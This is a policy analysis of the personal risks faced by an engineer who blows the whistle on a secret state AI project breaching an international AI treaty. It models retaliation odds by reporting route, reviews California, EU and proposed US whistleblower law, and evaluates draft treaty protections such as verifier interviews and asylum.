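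An engineer who reports a breach is easier to identify if her team is small. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted the people credited with building several well-known models. OpenAI listed 287 of its own people for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. If security officers knew only that one of 287 people had talked, each would have a 0.3% chance of being the source. In a team of 12, the chance would be 8%. If the engineer once objected to the project, and the officers think she is ten times as likely as each colleague to have talked, her chance rises to 48% in the team of 12 but only 3% in the team of 287.

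More than 12 people probably know something, since Baker and colleagues point out that a large secret project also needs builders, chip suppliers, maintenance staff and accountants. A report limited to facts that these people also know would be harder to trace to the insider. A breach of the research ban might involve far fewer people. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models required less computing capacity than eight high-end chips provide. Teams may also shrink as AI takes over more of the work, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

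The engineer would also struggle to find similar work. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as tight-knit, and in the famous cases they examine, reporting harmed the whistleblower's career 43–57% of the time. The treaty would make her search harder by outlawing much of the work she is trained to do. Scher informally estimates that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. In terms of the dependence theory, she would need her employer more than an engineer does today. Her employer would also need her, because few people have her skills, but a government that fears exposure may accept the delay to the project from losing her.

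AI companies can also threaten a whistleblower's savings, because much of their staff's pay comes as equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The engineer could not seek similar publicity without revealing the secret.

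Foreign employees who lose their jobs may also lose their right to stay in the country. This risk matters less inside a classified project, since governments usually reserve such work for citizens, but it could silence people less directly involved, such as a supplier's technician on a work visa.

### The likelihood of retaliation

The estimate below starts from a rate of 20%. This is close to the 2010 survey's figure for US federal employees who reported wrongdoing and were identified, 22% of whom said they had suffered an actual reprisal. The rate comes from ordinary offices because nobody has surveyed the staff of covert programmes. The estimate first assumes that the engineer's name becomes known.

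Three predictors seem to raise the odds of retaliation: the wrongdoer is powerful, superiors approved the wrongdoing, and the insider reports it outside the organization. If each one doubles the odds, a starting risk of 20% (odds of 0.25) rises to 67% (odds of 0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2).

The doublings are assumptions that no study has measured for a case like this. The closest measured figure is the US military study's odds ratio of 1.7 for rank. A multiplier for external reporting is the least justified, since retaliation often comes before the external report.

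The predictors also overlap. If a government ordered the project, that one fact means both that the wrongdoer is powerful and that superiors approve. Insiders also have more reason to report outside the organization when nobody inside can stop the wrongdoing. If the three predictors together only quadruple the odds of retaliation, the odds become 1, and the risk is 50%.

The table shows how much the estimate depends on these choices. The 36% column uses the share of federal employees identified as whistleblowers who perceived either a reprisal or a threat, and the 10% column shows the result if 20% is double the true rate.

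| Assumed effect of the three predictors | Odds multiplied by | Starting rate 10% | Starting rate 20% | Starting rate 36% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% | 20% | 36% |
| Each multiplies the odds by 1.5 | 3.4 | 27% | 46% | 65% |
| Three doublings that overlap | 4 | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| Three separate doublings | 8 | 47% | 67% | 82% |
| Each triples the odds | 27 | 75% | 87% | 94% |

An adviser could defend almost any figure from 30% to 80%. The adviser could honestly tell the engineer that retaliation is at least as likely as not if her name comes out, and that the difference between 50% and 67% reflects a judgement about overlap rather than evidence.

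An alternative starting rate is the 57–67% found in the famous cases. It may suit her better, because a fifth of those cases came from intelligence, but it already reflects external reports of continuing wrongs, so it needs no multiplier. The match between the 67% in the famous cases and the 67% from three doublings doesn't confirm the estimate, because different assumed multipliers would have given a different result.

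### Three routes

Both the predictors of retaliation and the chance of exposure differ by reporting route. The chances of exposure below are also assumptions, and they affect the estimated risk as much as the multipliers do.

**Management.** The main advantage of reporting to a superior who already knows about the project is that it probably breaks no secrecy law. But her managers would know her name at once, and because they run the project on the government's behalf, they may be unable to stop it even if they want to. Of the predictors, power and approval apply here, but the external channel does not. Together, those two double the odds of retaliation if they overlap completely and quadruple them if they are separate, which gives a risk of 33–50%.

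**The domestic regulator.** Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party would have an agency that penalizes banned research. That agency would belong to the government that ordered the project. The engineer's adviser would need to know who appoints its head, whether its staff may lawfully hear about a classified project, and whether the agency could refuse a minister's request for her name. The evidence from British callers doesn't show that going to a regulator raises the risk, so the estimate for an identified reporter stays at 33–50%. If her chance of exposure is 70%, her overall risk is 23–35%.

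**The verifier.** A government may see a report to a foreign or international body as a betrayal, so the full range of multipliers applies and her risk if identified is 50–67%. Such a body has less reason to reveal her name, but her government may be watching her contacts with it. Her chance of exposure is hard to estimate from the famous cases because only four of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers are known to have sought anonymity. Two of the four, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, gave US government secrets to publishers and lost their anonymity, which is compatible with a true exposure rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

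| Route | Risk if identified | Assumed chance of exposure | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 33–50% | 100% | 33–50% |
| Domestic regulator | 33–50% | 70% | 23–35% |
| Verifier, if she makes contact herself | 50–67% | 60% | 30–40% |
| Verifier, in a routine interview that all relevant staff attend | 50–67% | 30% | 15–20% |

These figures leave out reprisals based on suspicion alone, which a government can impose on a whole team. An employer can hardly dismiss 12 essential engineers to be sure of punishing the one who made the report, but security officers can question all 12 and stop them from travelling.

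If the insider complains to her managers before she goes to the verifier, her chance of exposure is close to 100%, and her overall risk rises from 30–40% to 50–67%.

### How severe the retaliation would be

For many people, contacting the verifier would be more dangerous than reporting to management, even though these figures suggest it is slightly safer, because the likely punishment is much worse. Managers who want to keep the project secret have good reason to handle an internal complaint quietly, perhaps by moving the engineer to other work, whereas a government that catches her talking to a foreign body can readily charge her with a crime.

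Suppose that 5% of retaliation cases lead to prosecution when the insider reported internally, 20% when she reported to the domestic regulator and 50% when she reported to the verifier. These shares are invented. Combined with the upper figures in the table, they give the engineer a 2.5% risk of prosecution if she tells management, 7% if she tells the regulator and 20% if she contacts the verifier herself. If she counts every reprisal equally, contacting the verifier is safer than telling management, but it carries eight times the risk of prosecution.

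The average time served in the four state cases would be a poor guide to her risk of a long prison sentence, because one man served 18 years and another served none. Her adviser can more usefully ask whether she, her husband and her son could leave the country before the government identified her.

The insider's own work on the project adds to her risk, because the draft treaty would require each party to punish the banned research she has been doing. A government could prosecute her for that work and present the case as enforcement of the treaty, much as Russia charged Rodchenkov with abuse of office.

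### What current law covers

California has the best-known American law on AI whistleblowers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by two lawyers who represent whistleblowers, explains its scope. The law applies only to the largest AI developers. It requires them to set up anonymous reporting channels and limits their use of confidentiality agreements to silence staff. It protects safety warnings only if they concern a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. It does not expressly let a whistleblower recover lost earnings.

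The law may not protect the engineer at all. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Her job is to train models. A breach of a treaty limit also may not pose a catastrophic risk by itself.

Congress may also override the state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

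In the European Union, the AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive is stronger than SB 53 in some ways. Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. The directive also covers relatives who could face work-related retaliation themselves. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place. A secret state project could easily fall within both exceptions.

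The United States has no federal law written for AI insiders. The main proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025 and the Senate referred to a committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorization act, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues still described the protections as proposals in August, and Congress had not finished the defence act in early October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the armed services committees. Anyone advising an American client will need to check whether the final act includes the amendment.

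The bill would help an ordinary AI employee a good deal. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) compare it with best practice. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They would need only a reasonable belief that a violation or danger exists, and would have to show that their report contributed to the reprisal, not that it was the sole cause. Those who succeed could get their jobs back with double back pay. Gitau and colleagues also find gaps. The bill does not mention immigration status or equity, and it excludes outside evaluators who test a developer's models under a partnership.

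The bill would help the engineer much less. It protects reports of violations of federal law, and a breach of a treaty might not be one unless Congress had passed a law to carry the treaty out. She could instead report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. But the bill covers such a report only if the company has failed to respond appropriately to the danger, and Gitau and colleagues warn that an employer could cite any token response as a defence. More fundamentally, the bill restrains employers, not prosecutors, and prosecution is her greatest danger.

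An existing law protects employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing, but it excludes an intelligence agency's contractors when they report on that agency's activities. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, by the lawyer Jacqueline Brown, describes a House subcommittee's proposal for the Defense Department to collect reports of AI incidents, with protection for the people who disclose them. The program might help the engineer if her project belonged to the department and somebody outside the project read her report.

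None of these laws protects a person who gives state secrets to a foreign body. Gitau and colleagues list the outside recipients allowed under the federal bill as the Attorney General, regulatory and law enforcement agencies, and Congress. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) likewise presents the bill as a remedy for agreements that discourage disclosures to the federal government. In Europe, classified information is exempt, so protection depends on each country's secrecy law. Unless the treaty and her own country's legislation make the verifier a lawful recipient, the engineer should assume that she has no legal protection if she reports to it.

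### Treaty provisions that would lower the risk

Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues would make the verifier a lawful recipient of disclosures. It would protect anyone, including employees, public officials and suppliers, who in good faith gives the coalition or a party credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. It would also protect family members and close associates whom the disclosure puts at risk.

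The parties would have to prevent dismissal, harassment, imprisonment, visa cancellation and restrictions on movement, among other reprisals. Confidentiality agreements could not block a protected disclosure, and mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the treaty. The parties would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, provide travel documents and coordinate safe transit. Article X of a version published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has nearly identical clauses.

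Baker and colleagues focus on contact between insiders and the verifier. They propose that companies periodically send all relevant staff to a nearby building secured by the verifier. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody would stand out by staying longer. The verifier would show employees what the company had declared about their work and ask whether it was accurate. An engineer who did not know that her project broke the treaty could still notice that the company's description of it was false.

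| Provision | Predictor it would weaken | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Routine private interviews for all relevant staff | The employer knows or can guess who reported | The inspected state helps to decide who is relevant |
| Anonymous channels | The employer knows or can guess who reported | A small team leaves few suspects |
| Asylum and safe transit | The wrongdoer has power over the reporter | She has to get out of the country first |
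| Protection of relatives | The wrongdoer has power over the reporter's family | Relatives who stay behind remain within reach |
| Ban on retaliation, with confidentiality agreements void | The law gives no protection | The accused state has to enforce it |
| Public orders from leaders to report violations | Managers are hostile or unsupportive | The same leaders may have ordered the violation |

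The last provision comes from Scher, who cites as precedent a 1973 directive in which the head of the CIA, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such an order could embolden an official whose ministry had acted without the government's approval. It would do little for the engineer if her head of government had approved the project.

Under the assumptions above, routine interviews would help her most. By leaving officials unsure who reported the breach, they would halve her chance of exposure from 60% to 30% and cut her overall risk from 30–40% to 15–20%. A ban on retaliation would have to restrain officials who are already angry and know who she is. If it halved the odds of reprisal once she was identified, her risk at that stage would fall from 50–67% to 33–50%, and her overall risk would be 20–30%.

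The two proposals conflict on whether a researcher's home state should be allowed to oversee interviews. Scher and colleagues would allow it in order to prevent misconduct, and Scher repeats the idea. That is reasonable if the danger is a foreign inspector who seeks trade secrets, but it would ruin the interview for an engineer whose home state is the wrongdoer. Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for interviews, but its inspectors question staff in the presence of the inspected state's representatives, so it is not a precedent for private ones. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, the state would have no one in the room. To guard against misconduct, the parties would agree on the questions in advance, and employees could tell their government afterwards if the verifier had pressed them for anything else.

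Article X also leaves a gap in confidentiality. One paragraph lets the verifier and the parties disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but another has the verifier pass all the information it receives to the United States and China for their own checks. If the engineer worked for either government, her report could reach the people she accused. Removing her name would not be enough to hide her identity in a team of 12. The drafters could close the gap by requiring the verifier to withhold insider reports from the accused state until an inspection had produced other evidence.

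An inspection might never happen, however. Under the draft, the council that governs the agreement has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own site. The version in the book requires only a majority. If an inspection were blocked, the engineer would be left exposed to suspicion while the project kept running.

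**Financial rewards** appear in several of the proposals. Scher points to the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. A reward could replace the insider's lost salary, but it would not make retaliation less likely. It could even make her easier to convict, because a prosecutor could tell the court that a foreign body had paid her for state secrets. A treaty breach might also produce no fine from which to pay her.

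### Whether a state would honour these provisions

A government that secretly breaks a treaty's central rule has little reason to keep its promise to protect the people who expose it. The promise may even do harm by persuading someone to speak who would otherwise have stayed safe. In 1931, for example, a German court punished Ossietzky and Kreiser for an article about secret air units even though it accepted that the article was true.

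Some of the protection does not depend on the accused state, since other countries grant asylum and the verifier controls its own records and buildings. This helps an engineer who is already abroad with her family. It helps much less if she is at home and her government has taken her passport, because she could not use the treaty's travel documents without that government's permission.

Another reply is that breaking the whistleblower clauses could be easier to detect than breaking the limit on training. A state can hide a computing project, but the verifier will notice if staff stop coming to interviews. Baker and colleagues suggest that other parties could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or could define the refusal itself as a violation. Such rules would protect the interview programme better than they would protect any one person,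 because a state that lets the interviews continue can still punish somebody months later for an apparently unrelated reason.

Some people in the government may also be unaware of the breach or oppose it. If a domestic law implements Article X, a judge could use it to throw out a prosecution, and a minister who needs foreign goodwill could use it as an excuse to drop one, as Russia did with the flaws in its case against Mirzayanov. But this kind of help usually comes after an arrest.

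Researchers disagree about how well insider reporting would work even if states kept their word. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because a state might restrict a project to a small, loyal group whose members would all lie. No treaty clause can remove that possibility, and nobody has tested whether insiders would report a secret AI project. Scher and colleagues think intelligence work would probably expose large projects but might miss one with a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

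Even imperfect protection for whistleblowers could be valuable to a treaty. Suppose 12 engineers work on a project that breaches the treaty, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 46%. If better protection raises each engineer's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report rises to 72%. Real colleagues' decisions would not be independent, since a government would choose them for their loyalty, but even a rough version of this effect might deter the government from starting the project.

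An engineer who reports her government's breach of an AI treaty takes a personal risk that benefits the treaty's other parties. A treaty drafter can reasonably count a modest rise in reporting as a success. The engineer's adviser should treat the treaty's promises as lowering her risk only where she could rely on them without her government's help. Before she discloses anything, the adviser should also ask the verifier how it would keep her name out of a report that her government may read.
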